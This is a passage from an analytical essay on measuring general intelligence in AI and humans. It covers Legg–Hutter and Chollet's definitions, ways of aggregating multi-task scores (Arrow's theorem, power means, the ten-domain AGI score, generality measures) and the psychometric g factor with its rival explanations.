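Even with this reply, the ranking of learners still depends on which problems they are likely to meet. Lattimore and Hutter accept that simplicity is a bias, though they call it a universal one because it favours no particular style of structured problem. The reply also does little to defend the Legg–Hutter score. If a million random-looking labels compress to half their length on one reasonable machine, they will compress to about half on any other, because the compiler that translates between the machines adds only a few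 hundred bits. But the environments that dominate the score have descriptions of at most 100 bits, so the compiler can be longer than the description it translates.

Ebtekar and colleagues go further and argue that "simplicity" can stand for any preference, since for any distribution over data one can devise a language in which the likeliest data have the shortest descriptions. They propose choosing the language according to what the observer already knows. Someone who owns a copy of *Hamlet* can specify the whole text by its title, while someone who has never come across it would need the play itself, or a compressed version. They prove that an idealised predictor that favours short programs and has access to everything the observer knows does worse than another predictor only to the extent that the other's code contains further information about the data. This is a principled way to choose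 a language, but it gives different observers different measures. The proof also covers only prediction with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't solve the problem of Leike and Hutter's trapped agent.

### Chollet's measure of learning

The Legg–Hutter sum also counts reward regardless of how the agent got it, a weakness that no choice of weights can fix. Leike and Hutter note that an agent could score almost as well as AIXI by looking up AIXI's early actions in a table, since later rewards add so little. Legg and Hutter knew of this kind of objection, but wrote that if an agent succeeds in a huge range of environments, they do not care whether it uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table.

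Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, because developers can raise a system's skill by supplying prior knowledge and training data. The definition takes account of what the system knew at the start, its experience, how difficult it is to generalise from that experience to the task, and the range of tasks considered. Suppose two programs reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 50 games and the other after 5 million. If they began with the same knowledge, the first is more intelligent by Chollet's definition. If its engineers had written a winning strategy into it, its performance after 50 games would be very little evidence of intelligence. A look-up table would show no learning, because all its skill would count as prior knowledge.

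This is closer to what was missing from the chess argument in the previous section, because if an agent has learned unfamiliar things quickly before, there is at least some reason to expect it to learn the next one quickly.

Chollet's efficiency measure still depends on a choice of tasks, because efficiency is always measured over some scope. He holds that human intelligence is broad but still specialised, which puts him nearer to LeCun than to Hassabis in their dispute. He rejects both the view of the mind as a collection of special-purpose programs and the view of it as a blank slate that can turn any experience into any skill. People start with innate priors that help much more with some problems than with others. He therefore describes his set of test puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), as a measure of a "human-like" form of general intelligence, and designed it around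 priors as close as possible to innate human ones.

Priors and experience are also hard to measure. Chollet builds his definition on algorithmic information theory, the same mathematics of program length that Legg and Hutter used, so the amount of prior knowledge in a system depends partly on the language used to describe it. One would also have to estimate how much prior knowledge evolution gave a person, or decide how much of a language model's training text was relevant to the task.

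### A different measure for each weighting

General intelligence, in the sense of performance over many tasks, is still a meaningful idea, unlike Rao's triangular water. Once somebody fixes the environments, the rewards and the reference machine, the Legg–Hutter score is a definite number, even though nobody can calculate it exactly. Chollet's efficiency is also definite once somebody fixes the scope and a way to count priors. Neither measure involves experience in Nagel's sense. But each weighting of the tasks defines a different quantity, and considering every possible task does not single one out. Somebody still has to choose the weighting by choosing a reference machine, which makes the choice harder to see.

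A mark in arithmetic also depends on choices, such as how much long division to include. This rarely worries people, because someone good at arithmetic outscores someone bad at it on almost any reasonable selection of sums. A defender of general intelligence could hope that reasonable weightings of a much wider set of tasks would likewise rank agents in much the same order. Whether they do depends on how abilities correlate in actual people and machines, which no theorem about all computable environments can settle.

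Somebody who fears AI needs only a weighting over the problems that arise in a world like ours, with other people in it. They can ignore environments in which the first move leads to reward forever or no reward ever. But they have to say which problems they mean, and then show that a high score on those problems brings the abilities they fear.

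## Turning several abilities into one ranking

Even after deciding which problems matter and scoring systems on each, someone who wants to say that one system is more intelligent than another has to combine the scores. Several critics think there is no good way to do this, because intelligence consists of many abilities that can vary separately.

### The case against a single scale

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly rejects the common picture of intelligence as a ladder, with small animals near the bottom, geniuses higher up and future AI above them. He sees no evidence that animals as different as parrots, octopuses and gorillas fall into a single order of intelligence. A squirrel, he says, remembers for years exactly where several thousand acorns are, which no human could do, but it is much worse than humans at other things. He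 concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

Kelly also argues that no designer can optimise every dimension at once, so a mind that does everything will do each job worse than a specialist. The psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, where she says there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural", because different problems need different abilities and some of these trade off against each other. Young children, for example, learn fast because their minds change easily, but this also makes them poor at long-term planning.

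These trade-offs limit a designer with fixed resources. A phone's camera is worse than a separate camera at the same price, but it is better than many separate cameras from 2000, and the phone does many other things. Gopnik's conflict arises inside one brain, but an engineer could run a fast learner and a patient planner side by side. So a general system need not be weak, although a specialist with the same resources will usually do its own job better.

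In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel call an intelligence "familiar" to the degree that it resembles ours. They expect AI to be "strange", with a mix of superhuman and subhuman abilities that no person has. They argue against the linear model, in which AI climbs a single scale from narrow systems through human level to superintelligence. They imagine somebody building a Model X that lists every type of task, weights each one, and adds a penalty for serious incompetence at anything important. Model X might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but they reply that there will always be a Model Y, about as plausible, that gives a very different number.

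The linear model also affects how people interpret mistakes. A change to a photograph that no person would notice can make an image-recognition program mislabel it, and some critics take this as proof that such programs understand nothing. If all minds lay on one line, a mistake that no human would make might place the program far below us. If abilities vary separately, the mistake shows little more than a specific weakness. People fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence.

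Chilson and Schwitzgebel do not construct Model Y. They accept that chess machines are narrower than humans by almost any plausible measure, so some comparisons hold even when the model changes.

### Rankings that need no weights

If one system is at least as good as another at everything and better at something, it ranks higher under any weighting that counts every ability. Mathematicians call an ordering based only on such comparisons a partial order, because it can leave some pairs unranked, such as Kelly's squirrel and a human. "Smarter than humans" still has a clear meaning in a partial order, but a machine would have to be at least as good as us at everything and better at something.

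Partial orders leave most pairs of systems unranked when abilities are unrelated. If two systems differ on ten abilities, and each is equally likely to lead on any one of them, the chance that one system leads on all ten is 1 in 512. Adding more abilities leaves even more pairs unranked, because a new ability can remove an existing ranking but can't reverse it.

For many decisions, a system can be the better choice without leading on every test. Suppose one system scores 80, 75 and 70 on three tests and another scores 60, 65 and 72. Neither scores higher on all three, but the first has the higher weighted average unless the third test counts for more than five-sixths of the total. Anyone who prefers the second system would have to justify giving that test so much weight.

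### What an average assumes

An average ranks every pair of systems, but we first have to decide how far strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. For example, we have to decide whether a system that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 on three tests should rank above one that scores 0.6 on all three.

| Kind of average | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (add the scores and divide by three) | 0.63 | 0.60 |
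| Geometric (multiply the scores and take the cube root) | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Harmonic (divide three by the sum of the reciprocals) | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The uneven system wins on the arithmetic mean and loses on the other two. All three belong to one family of averages of n scores, s₁ to sₙ:

M_p = ((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p).

Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean and setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean, while the geometric mean is the limit as p approaches 0. The lower p is, the more a low score pulls down the average. As p falls without limit, the average approaches the worst score. The two systems in the table switch order when p falls below about 0.8, which is a fairly small departure from the arithmetic mean.

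The right value of p depends on what the abilities are for. A quiz team can make up for knowing little about sport by knowing a lot of history, but a pilot's skill in the air cannot make up for being unable to land.

Ranking systems by how many tests they win avoids averages altogether, but it can go in circles.

| System | Coding | Mathematics | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 70 |
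| B | 70 | 90 | 50 |
| C | 50 | 70 | 90 |

In tests of coding, mathematics and translation, system A beats B on coding and translation, B beats C on coding and mathematics, and C beats A on mathematics and translation. Each system therefore beats one rival on most of the tests and loses to the other on most of them, so comparing systems by majority of tests puts none of them first.

The economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about elections explains why this is hard to repair. It covers rules that turn any set of voters' rankings of three or more candidates into one overall ranking without cycles. Suppose such a rule puts candidate A above candidate B whenever every voter does, and its order for A and B depends only on how the voters order those two. The rule must then always copy the strict preferences of one particular voter, a "dictator". Researchers apply the theorem to multi-task benchmarks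 by treating each task as a voter and each system as a candidate. A dictator is then a single task that settles the whole ranking, which defeats the purpose of having several.

Averaging each system's rank across tasks, a common method, avoids both cycles and dictators, so by Arrow's theorem it must break another condition. Suppose three tasks rank the systems A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. B has the best average rank, 1.6 against 1.8 for A. Without C, A's average improves to 1.4 and B's stays at 1.6, so A takes the lead. The order of A and B therefore depends on whether C is included, even though C is worse than B on every task.

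Arrow's theorem covers rules that use only the order in which each test ranks the systems. An average of scores also uses the size of the gaps between systems, so the theorem may not apply to it. But averaging assumes that ten points on one test count as much as ten points on another. If systems score between 10 and 90 on a coding test and between 48 and 52 on a mathematics test, the coding test will determine most rankings even though the two tests have equal weight.

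### A score built from ten domains

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines a score of this kind for human-level AI, with a well-educated adult as the standard. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test results. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities, such as visual processing, and divides those into narrow ones, such as scanning a scene. The paper uses ten domains, each weighted 10%, and adapts tests of human ability to measure them. A system that passes every test scores 100%.

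| Domain (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

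Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. The results cover two models from one company, the newer from 2025, so they don't show what later systems can do.

The ranking of these two models does not depend on weighting the domains equally. GPT-5 is at least as good as GPT-4 in all ten domains and better in seven, so it outranks GPT-4 in the strict sense, and any of the averages above would also place it higher unless a zero made the two tie. This is a counterexample to the idea that minds with many abilities can never be ranked, though a favourable one, since a company builds a successor to improve on its predecessor. Different weights would, however, change GPT-5's total of 57% and therefore its distance from 100%.

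The scale also stops at the human standard. GPT-5 has full marks in mathematics, so a successor that proved new theorems would score no higher there. Hendrycks and colleagues intended this limit because they wanted to measure what educated individuals can commonly do, but it means the score reflects an AI's deficits and not its superhuman strengths.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the proponents of this definition cannot revise the established theory behind it to suit themselves, but that they still choose the weights, the rule for combining scores and how to adapt human tests. They also choose what to leave out. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues excluded six physical or sensory domains from a standard list of 16 broad abilities. They explain that they want to measure the mind,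 not the quality of its sensors and limbs.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory, but its measure of generality gives half the weight to sensorimotor ability and splits the other half equally among quantitative, fluid, visual and verbal reasoning. A program that reasoned perfectly but could not act in the physical world would score 0.5, while a program without a body could reach 100% under the ten-domain definition. Psychologists' evidence about human abilities doesn't settle which is right, because the disagreement is over which abilities to count.

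### Penalising weak domains

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, accepts the ten domains but objects to the arithmetic mean, because it lets an excellent score in mathematics offset a complete lack of memory. He argues that abilities depend on one another, as reasoning depends on working memory, so the weakest can limit the rest. He therefore averages M_p over all p from −1 to 1. Using an earlier version of the scores, in which GPT-5 had 58%, he obtains 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

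| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 27 | 58 |
| p = 0.5 | 16 | 50 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0 | 16 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0 | 0 |
| Fourati's average over p | 7 | 24 |

Some of these figures are fragile because GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage. A single zero should make the geometric mean zero, and GPT-5 gets 16 only because Fourati replaces each zero with a floor of one millionth. With a floor 1,000 times smaller, the same scores would give 8, and with a floor of 1% they would give about 40. Fourati also estimates that if a future model scored 30% for memory storage and otherwise matched GPT-5, the arithmetic mean would rise by three points, while the geometric mean would rise from 16 to about 55.

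The overall score also depends on how abilities are divided into domains. GPT-5's 70% for on-the-spot reasoning is an average of its scores on narrower skills, including a zero for adapting to unstated rules. When Fourati applies a geometric mean within that domain, the 70% becomes 19% or 5%, depending on whether he weights the skills. Dividing abilities more finely exposes more zeros, so a rule that penalizes zeros then gives lower scores.

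Fourati supports his measure by comparing it with results on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to Chollet's puzzles. Versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% there, which is closer to his 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, because the percentage of puzzles a model solves depends on how hard the designers made them, so an easier set could have matched the 58% instead.

Fourati's general point about bottlenecks is sound, but how much a missing ability matters depends on the job. A model that forgets everything between sessions is poorly suited to work that lasts several months, but it may still be able to write a program in an afternoon. Fourati accepts that no single number can fully capture general intelligence, and recommends reporting the whole curve of M_p alongside the average.

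### Measuring generality apart from capability

An average can also give the same score to systems that differ in a way that matters for this debate. A system can score 50% by solving all the easy problems or by solving a random half of the easy and hard ones. In 2021, José Hernández-Orallo, a researcher in AI evaluation, and his colleagues proposed a way to distinguish these cases.

Their method needs a record of which tasks an agent solved and a difficulty for each task. From these they plot ψ(h), the share of tasks of difficulty h that the agent solves. Its capability, Ψ, is the area under this curve. If H is the average difficulty of the agent's successes, with every level of difficulty counting equally, then

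spread = √(Ψ × (2H − Ψ)), and generality = 1 / spread.

An agent that solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it has an H of exactly half its capability. Its spread is then zero and its generality infinite. Successes scattered among harder tasks raise H and lower generality. On a scale of difficulty from 0 to 10, three agents with equal capability can differ completely:

| What the agent solves | Capability | H | Spread | Generality |
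|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to 5, nothing harder | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | infinite |
| Half the tasks at every level | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Nothing up to 5, everything harder | 5 | 7.5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

To compare tests with different scales, the researchers also use a normalised version. It gives these three agents scores of 1, 0 and −1.

In a test of 23 mazes, 496 people had an average normalised generality of 0.31. About 13% of them scored below zero, meaning they did relatively better on the harder mazes. Capability and generality were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.03. On puzzles that involve finding the missing letter in a series, 48 people averaged 0.45. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions were very capable but less general than most of the people, because they solved difficult series of the kind they were built for and failed simple series of other kinds.

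The measure also applies to animals. Ten rats had to pick out a new smell from up to 72 they had already met. Most did about equally well however many smells they had to remember, so their generality was low. In a test of recognising distorted pictures, humans scored higher than macaques and six neural networks on both capability and generality. When the pictures were easy, humans and macaques always scored above 0.6, and none of the networks did. The networks all date from 2021 or earlier.

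The method measures each agent separately, so adding other agents to the study doesn't change an agent's score. Psychologists' general factor can't be measured this way because it describes a population. But the method measures generality only over the tasks in the test. For example, a calculator that handles every sum up to ten digits and none beyond would have infinite generality on an arithmetic test.

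The result also depends on who finds the tasks difficult. Scientific American describes Moravec's paradox, the observation from 1988 that what is easy for people is often hard for machines, and vice versa. A robot that can multiply huge numbers but can't turn a doorknob looks erratic if tasks are ranked by how hard humans find them, while a human looks erratic if they are ranked by how hard machines find them. Among machines, too, the measure of difficulty can change which one ranks first. When the researchers tested 419 programs that classify irises by species, a neural network was the most capable on one measure and a simpler statistical method was the most capable on another.

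### Generality without intelligence

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose keeping the concept of generality and dropping that of intelligence. They conclude that evaluators need only the aim of building systems that do many tasks well. They argue that this aim doesn't require believing that some fixed set of tasks captures ability, or that a real property called intelligence lies behind success. For example, an engineer can try to make a robot good at handball, badminton and polo without believing in "athletic intelligence".

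They are right that the aim does not require either belief. They mainly define generality as a system's expected performance on tasks drawn from some distribution, and they support this definition with results from multitask learning, the study of how systems learn several tasks together. Averaging over n independent tasks cuts the error by a factor of about √n, so a test with 100 tasks is about ten times as accurate as one with a single task. A high score then predicts average performance on further tasks from the same distribution, which is part of what a coherent measure should do.

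Someone still has to choose the distribution of tasks, just as someone had to choose the weights in Legg and Hutter's sum. Dhar and colleagues ask only for a "diverse and representative" sample of tasks, but a sample can be representative only of a particular collection of tasks. Adding more tasks makes the estimate of the average over the chosen distribution more accurate, but it gives no reason to choose that distribution.

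They also borrow the 2021 idea that generality is the reciprocal of spread, but they calculate spread differently, as

S² = ∫ (h − H)² ψ(h) dh.

This formula no longer gives zero for an agent that solves every task up to some difficulty. Such an agent gets a generality of 0.31 if it stops at difficulty 5, but only 0.11 if it reaches 10. An agent that solves only tasks between 9 and 10 gets 3.5, although it fails every easier task. The formula gives specialists higher scores, so it cannot support the case for generality.

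### The comparison with physical fitness

A defender of general intelligence can grant that it has many dimensions and compare it to physical fitness. One person may be the better sprinter and another the better high jumper, and no formula for combining their results into one score is uniquely correct. We still call some people fitter than others, and the word is useful because people who do well at one physical test tend to do well at others. Somebody who runs ten kilometres in 40 minutes can probably climb stairs without gasping. A term can therefore have unclear boundaries and still support inferences, contrary to what Rao says of pseudo-traits.

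There are reasons to expect AI's abilities to correlate too. A method that can learn to tell dogs from squirrels can usually learn to tell cats from teapots, and making it fail only on cats would take extra work. Developers also have a motive to spend money where a system is weakest, because a serious weakness can make its strengths less useful.

Both reasons have limits. A learning method that works on many problems may still produce networks that can each do only one. And developers can't always add the ability a system lacks. On the ten-domain score, OpenAI's models rose from 4 to 10 in mathematics between 2023 and 2025 but stayed at zero for long-term memory storage.

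Fitness is also a useful idea mainly within one species. A salmon swims faster than any athlete but cannot climb stairs, so its swimming speed doesn't predict how it would do on the rest of a human fitness test. Likewise, a single scale for machines is useful only if abilities correlate among machines, and a scale for both people and machines requires the same abilities to correlate in both.

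## The general factor in human test scores

In people, different mental abilities are correlated. Someone who scores above average on a vocabulary test also tends to score above average on arithmetic, puzzles about shapes and repeating strings of digits. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. It is one of the most replicated findings in their field, but they agree much less about its cause.

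Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, compared schoolchildren's results in classics, French, English, mathematics, music and telling musical pitches apart. All 15 correlations between these six measures were positive, from 0.40 for pitch and music to 0.83 for classics and French.

Marks in French and English correlated at 0.67. English marks therefore account for about 45% of the variance in French marks, which is the square of the correlation, though people often take the figure to be 67%. Predicting each child's French mark from their English mark would still produce errors about three-quarters as large as guessing the class average every time.

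### The one-factor model

Spearman proposed that each score has two parts:

score on test i = λᵢ × g + sᵢ.

Here *g* is the child's general intelligence and sᵢ is everything specific to that test, including luck. The loading, λᵢ, measures how strongly the test depends on *g*. If *g* and the scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the loading is also the correlation between the test and *g*. Spearman assumed that the specific parts are unrelated to *g* and to each other. Two tests then have only *g* in common, and the correlation between them is the product of their loadings.

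Suppose that four tests have loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The model predicts these correlations:

| | Arithmetic | Shapes | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary (loading 0.8) | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic (0.7) | | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Shapes (0.6) | | | 0.30 |
| Digits (0.5) | | | |

There are three ways to split the four tests into two pairs. Multiplying the correlations of the two pairs gives 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 or 0.40 × 0.42, and each product is 0.168. The products must be equal because each one multiplies all four loadings. Spearman looked for this equality in real data. In his own data, the three products for classics, French, mathematics and music are 0.42, 0.40 and 0.42.

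Larger and more varied sets of tests did not fit the pattern. The Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a standard IQ test, includes two spatial tasks (copying patterns with blocks and assembling puzzles) and two number tasks (arithmetic and repeating digits). In one Scottish sample, the three products for these four tasks are 0.27, 0.11 and 0.06. They differ because the spatial tasks have something in common besides *g*, and so do the number tasks.

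Psychologists kept *g* and added further factors for groups of similar tests. In the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which supplied the ten domains in the previous section, *g* is at the top of a hierarchy and accounts for the correlations between broad abilities. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues write in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (2021) that *g* usually accounts for 40–60% of the variance in intelligence tests.

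### What factor analysis can find

Factor analysis, the statistical method that produces *g*, starts from a table of correlations and looks for a few variables that would reproduce most of it. In *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), the statistician Cosma Shalizi describes using it in teaching to summarise ten attributes of different car models. The leading factor rises with price, weight, length, horsepower and everything else except fuel economy, so it amounts to the car's size. This is a good summary, but no one would expect to find a single part of the car that produces its size.

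Shalizi points out that if every correlation in a table is positive, factor analysis must produce a general factor on which every test has a positive loading. That factor will usually look substantial. When he generated 1,000 random tables of positive correlations between five imaginary tests, a single factor accounted for 47% of the variance on average. In his first table it accounted for 56%, which rose to 68% when he dropped the test that fitted worst. Test designers do something similar when they accept a new intelligence test only if it correlates well with the old ones.

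So finding *g* adds nothing to the finding that the correlations are positive. Those correlations still need an explanation, since algebra doesn't guarantee that children who are good at French will be good at mathematics. A single general ability is one possible explanation, and psychologists have proposed at least three others.

### Thomson's many small elements

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued from the 1910s onwards that Spearman's pattern could arise without any general ability. In his model, the mind contains a great many elements, which he called bonds and which might be inherited traits, facts or habits of thought. The bonds are independent, so a person's strength in one doesn't predict their strength in another. Each test draws on a random selection of bonds, and a person's score is the sum of their strengths in those bonds.

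Suppose there are 10,000 elements and two tests each use a random half. Of the 5,000 elements in one test, about 2,500 will also be in the other. Half of what determines one score therefore helps to determine the other, and the scores correlate at about 0.5. (One score still predicts only 25% of the variance in the other. The slip about 67% is tempting because a correlation can equal the proportion of causes that two tests share.)

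More generally, if two tests use fractions p and q of the N elements, they share about pqN of them, and the expected correlation is

r = pqN / √(pN × qN) = √p × √q.

The square root of each fraction takes the place of a loading. If the four tests in the table used 64%, 49%, 36% and 25% of the elements, the model would predict the same six correlations, so the three products would again equal 0.168.

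Shalizi simulated a version of this with 1,000 people, 11 tests and 2,766 independent abilities, only three of which contributed to every test. One factor accounted for 48% of the variance, and the scores passed a standard statistical test for a single common factor. Real IQ scores fail that test, so the model in this form makes *g* look stronger than it does in real data. He used the simulation to show that correlations do not prove a common cause, and did not claim that minds work this way.

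Tredoux (2025), who takes Spearman's side, replies that Thomson's model still contains general ability. He argues that because the elements can contribute to any test, each is a small piece of general ability, and the model has only divided *g* into parts. He also objects that chance does not explain why some tests draw on more elements than others, since Thomson assumed these fractions. The second objection is fair, though Spearman's theory does not explain its loadings any better. The first depends on what "general" means. Each of Thomson's elements is general in that it can contribute to any test, but a person can be strong in some elements and weak in others, and nothing raises or lowers them together.

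Correlations between test scores cannot show whether *g* is a single cause or the combined effect of many elements, as Thomson proposed. In *Measuring mental capacity* (2013), Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary call the two models "statistically indistinguishable", although they give radically different accounts of the brain. An experiment could distinguish them if it could change one cause at a time. Raising a true *g* should improve every test in proportion to its loading, while strengthening one of Thomson's elements should improve only the tests that use it. If Thomson is right, tests that each measured a single element would also not correlate, but such tests are probably impossible to build.

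The indirect evidence is mixed. The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck objected that brain damage sometimes causes very specific impairments, whereas it should impair abilities more generally if they draw on widely shared elements. They also noted that scores for repeating digits forwards and backwards correlate only modestly, even though the tasks obviously overlap. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, doubt that these findings are robust. Specific impairments are at least as hard to explain if *g* is a single mechanism.

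### Abilities that help each other grow

In an earlier paper, van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, proposed that abilities start out unrelated and become correlated as a child develops. A larger vocabulary makes it easier to follow an explanation, and better reasoning makes it easier to work out what a new word means. They called this mutualism and borrowed the equation from models of species that benefit one another:

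dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ, summed over every other ability j.

Ability i has a current level xᵢ and a growth rate aᵢ. Kᵢ, which depends on genes and environment, is the level it would reach unaided, and Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i. Growth stops when xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, so each ability ends at its own limit plus the help it gets from the others.

Two abilities can correlate without a common cause if they help each other. In a simple model, vocabulary and reasoning each end up at their own limit plus 0.2 times the final level of the other. A child whose limits are both 10 ends up with 12.5 in each. A second child, with a vocabulary limit of 15 and the same reasoning limit, ends up with about 17.7 in vocabulary and 13.5 in reasoning. The second child reasons better only because of the larger vocabulary. If the two limits vary independently and by the same amount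 from child to child, the final abilities will correlate at about 0.38.

With many abilities and equal strengths throughout, mutualism predicts exactly the same correlations as a one-factor model with equal loadings. Van der Maas and colleagues add that weak and patchy help between abilities is enough, even if some abilities hinder each other. The model has to allow for this because practice at one skill often does little for skills not closely related to it.

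Under mutualism, the correlations have to develop over time, whereas a *g* that is present from the start doesn't require this. The psychologist Gilles Gignac objected that the general factor is stable from age three, when under mutualism it should still be growing. Van der Maas and Kan replied that his main premise was wrong. A more direct test would follow the same children for years. If mutualism is right, those with unusually large vocabularies should later gain more in reasoning than their earlier reasoning scores would predict, and teaching vocabulary should produce some of the same gain.

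### Overlapping processes

Process overlap theory, by the psychologists Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway, revises Thomson's idea to fit findings on working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. In this theory, tests draw on executive processes, such as controlling attention, that contribute to verbal, numerical and spatial problems alike. They also draw on processes specific to one domain, such as picturing how a shape would look from behind.

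On this account, all tests draw on the same pool of executive processes, so they all correlate (Burgoyne et al., 2022). Tests in the same domain also share that domain's own processes, so they correlate more strongly and form clusters. This explains the extra correlation between the two spatial tasks in the Scottish data, which Spearman's original model could not account for. Kovacs and Conway simulated scores from their theory without including any single general ability, and found that a model with a general factor at the top fitted those scores.

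The theory predicts that tests from different domains will correlate more strongly the more they demand of executive processes. A difficult test that requires little control of attention should therefore have a low loading on *g*. The theory also requires that there be several executive processes that vary separately. If a single process explained nearly all of the correlation between tests, it would differ little from a real *g*.

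All of the explanations could also be partly right. Van der Maas and colleagues combine mutualism with overlapping tests in one model, where some abilities, such as working memory, help many more of the others than most do. The most influential ability in such a network could correlate almost perfectly with *g* without being the sole cause of anything.

### Treating a statistic as a thing

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould accused psychologists of reifying *g*, or treating an abstraction as an object. Van der Maas and colleagues explain the issue by comparing thermometers with economic indexes. Twenty thermometers rise and fall together because the temperature changes, so a factor computed from their readings would track a real cause. An economic index also summarises many figures that tend to move together, but a rise in the index does not make any company more profitable. Spearman's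 theory treats *g* as a real cause, like temperature. Kovacs and Conway (2019), in *What Is IQ?*, treat IQ as an index of specific abilities.

Tredoux answers that Thomson's followers also reify, since they believe in thousands of unseen elements instead of one. He has a point, because believing in unobserved causes is a normal part of science, and thermometers worked before anyone understood heat. The case for *g* as a cause therefore depends on evidence beyond the correlations. Defenders of *g* mainly cite its predictive power, its heritability and its stability across sets of tests.

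Prediction is the best established of these. Conway and colleagues report that *g* predicts academic achievement, job performance, income, health and longevity. But an index that combines several properties can predict as well as a measure of a single property, such as temperature. Shalizi imagines adding IQ, physical fitness and good looks into one score. He guesses that this score would predict success in life even better than IQ does, and nobody would take it for a single property of the person.

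A trait can be heritable without having a single cause. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait that goes with genetic differences in a given population. Shalizi gives the heritability of height as about 0.8 and that of triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, as about 0.5. Adding a person's height to their triglyceride level gives a meaningless quantity that is still heritable. A sum of thousands of independent abilities would be heritable for the same reason. Defenders of *g* make the stronger claim that it is the most heritable part of intelligence, which a rival theory does have to explain. According to van der Maas and colleagues, simulations of their combined model reproduce the tendency of tests with higher *g* loadings to be more heritable.

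Jensen also argued that any large and varied set of tests yields the same *g*, apart from measurement error. The psychologist Louis Thurstone held that each set yields an average of whatever abilities it happens to include. Much of the agreement between sets follows from the correlations themselves. If ten tests all correlate with each other at 0.5, the total of any five will correlate at 0.83 with the total of the other five. With twenty tests in each total, the correlation is 0.95. This is true whether the tests correlate because of a general ability, shared elements or mutual help.

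This stability matters more for the first demand than causes do, because it means reasonable ways of weighting mental tests largely agree on how to rank people. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe a deflationary view on which *g* is merely shorthand for how performances on several tests correlate. Even on that view, *g* supports inferences about people, so it is more useful than Rao's description of it as a pseudo-trait suggests.

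### Differences between people and mechanisms within them

Those inferences concern how people differ. Van der Maas and colleagues warn against inferring one general module in the brain from one general factor in a population. They point out that the amount of training might explain why some people play chess better than others but explain almost nothing about how anyone chooses a move. The cause of a factor might even lie outside the head. If some children miss a lot of school, they will tend to do worse in both French and mathematics, and attendance will show up as a common factor even if the two subjects use separate parts of the brain.

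Conversely, a mechanism can be essential to every task and have no effect on *g*. Correlations depend only on how far each person is from the average. Suppose every human has a learning mechanism that adds 50 points to every test score. Without it, the averages would all be 50 points lower, but the correlations, and therefore *g*, would be the same. Similarly, legs are indispensable for running, but the number of legs explains hardly any of the difference between fast and slow runners.

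This undermines one of Tredoux's larger claims. Vocabulary tests and abstract pattern puzzles both have high loadings on *g*. He takes this as a sign of a deeper unity between mental tasks, which he thinks must explain how humans can do algebraic topology when evolution never prepared them for it. The loadings show that people who do better than others on one of these tests tend to do better on the other. They do not explain why humans can do either, or why chimpanzees cannot learn topology. *g* and general intelligence, in the sense of whatever lets our species learn so many domains, could each exist without the other.

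### A scale for one population

Factor analysis calculates each test's weight from the correlations between the tests, so nobody has to decide how much vocabulary should count relative to arithmetic, although somebody still has to choose the tests. The resulting score also predicts how a person will do on mental tests that were not in the set, which an average of unrelated abilities could not do.

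A score on *g* is only a position relative to other people. IQ tests set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so a score of 130 is two standard deviations above the average of a reference group, not 30% more of some quantity. If everyone's abilities improved equally, a test with newly calculated averages would give everyone the same IQ as before. The scale has no zero and no unit that would apply to a mind outside the reference group.

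A program can take the same test, but the human loadings don't justify expecting a program with a high vocabulary score to reason well, since it may only have stored a dictionary. Researchers have to correlate test scores across machines to learn which abilities go together in them, just as they have to study rats to find a general factor in rats.

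## The general factor in AI benchmark scores

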